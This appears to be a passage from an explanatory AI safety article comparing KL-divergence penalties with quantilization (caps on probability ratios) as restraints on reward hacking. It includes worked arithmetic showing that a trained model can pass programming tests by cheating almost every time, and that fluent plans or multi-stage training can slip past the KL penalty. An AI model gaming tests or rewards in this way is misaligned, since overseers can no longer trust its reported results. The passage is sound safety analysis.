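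However, light tails do not seem to be enough for safety. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues found that optimising hard against a reward model eventually makes outputs worse by the standard the reward model was meant to represent. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the reward model's errors are not independent of usefulness. According to Hubinger and colleagues, Gao's team also found that an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance from M0 but did not further improve outputs by the true standard.

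### Capping the ratio

The KL averages the logarithm of M(x)/M0(x), so it can allow a very large ratio for some outputs. A stricter rule limits the ratio for every output. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer that follows such a rule. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top part of a base distribution, such as the actions people would take.

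A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top 10% of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution, even for kinds of harm the developer never thought of. If people in some role cause an average of $1 of damage a day, a quantilizer that uses their behaviour as its base distribution causes at most $10 a day on average.

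The forum post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places both rules in one family of divergences, in which the KL has order 1 and the logarithm of the largest ratio has infinite order. A cap of 100 on the ratio guarantees a KL of at most 4.6 nats, but the converse is false. If M0 does something once in a million attempts, M can do it at most once in 10,000 attempts under a cap of 100, but up to 38% of the time under a KL limit of 4.6 nats.

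Unlike KL bounds, caps on probability ratios can be combined. If M's probability for any text is at most ten times M0's, and M0's is at most five times H's, then M's is at most 50 times H's. But pre-training doesn't cap M0/H. In the example with J, a 0.1-quantilizer built on M0 could still write J 10% of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer could write J every time.

The cap also restricts useful behaviour. The same post describes a hypothetical AI that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. If its imitation of human solving succeeds once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer succeeds at most once in 10,000. An agent with a KL penalty could learn to solve the puzzles far more often, but possibly by a method no person would use.

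MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action up to ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and these factors multiply over separate decisions. After ten choices, a particular harmful sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the real aim was to travel far without falling. In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning scored well on the flawed reward but badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers did better on the real aim. However, a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping task, and in the other two the quantilizers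 did somewhat worse. Carey also shows that the guarantee is useful only if there is a limit to how much the reward can understate real performance.

Developers can choose the cap with the method in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of how a safe policy behaved. The developer states an acceptable average rate of violations, and the method reweights the records to estimate the risk at each cap. It then chooses the loosest cap for which the estimated risk is acceptable at that cap and at every stricter one. To keep the ratio below the cap, it rejects some of the optimised model's outputs. In experiments on designing biological sequences, a moderate limit sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs. The method needs a starting policy that is already known to be safe, and a pre-trained language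 model may not meet that requirement.

### How much closeness restrains current training

In 2025, contributors to alignment forums debated how much protection staying close to M0 gives in practice. One suggested that reward-trained language models find fewer bizarre solutions than the game-playing agents of the 2010s did, and that newer algorithms might be part of the reason. PPO and GRPO, for example, limit how far one update can change the probabilities of a model's actions. A model that has to get someone out of a burning building would then learn to blow the building up only if similar attempts had already earned rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy training favours solutions near the starting model, even without a KL penalty, which is consistent with this suggestion.

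Another contributor objected that the penalty mostly works at the level of sentences. It prevents gibberish, but a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating on the task. The arithmetic supports this objection. If M0 would adopt a bad plan once in 1,000 attempts, always adopting it adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence. Always making three word choices that M0 would each make 10% of the time adds the same amount. Over a response of 10,000 tokens, 6.9 nats averages 0.0007 nats per token, and every sentence can look normal.

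Cheating on a programming test is a realistic case. Suppose M0 never solves a problem honestly but passes by cheating once in 10,000 attempts. With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 0.05, G passes by cheating 99.998% of the time, and its KL divergence from M0 is 9.2 nats. A 0.1-quantilizer would pass by cheating at most once in 1,000 attempts.

One reader of Cohen and colleagues' paper suggested measuring closeness at several scales, for example by also comparing summaries of what the model did. A summary might show that a plan was abnormal even when each sentence was normal. The divergence from H would already include such differences, but nobody can compute that divergence.

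A different contributor argued that developers had adopted something like quantilization by accident when they added the KL penalty to stop outputs from turning into nonsense. The two have a similar purpose but very different strengths. With rewards between 0 and 1, no output is more than e^(1/β) times as likely under the penalty's target G as under M0. That limit is 2.7 at β = 1, but 485 million at β = 0.05.

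The same contributor warned that the KL penalty restrains the model less if developers train in several stages and measure the KL from the previous stage's model each time. If the reward stays the same, each stage multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). Ten stages at β = 0.5 therefore have the same target distribution as one stage at β = 0.05, even though no single stage moves the model very far.
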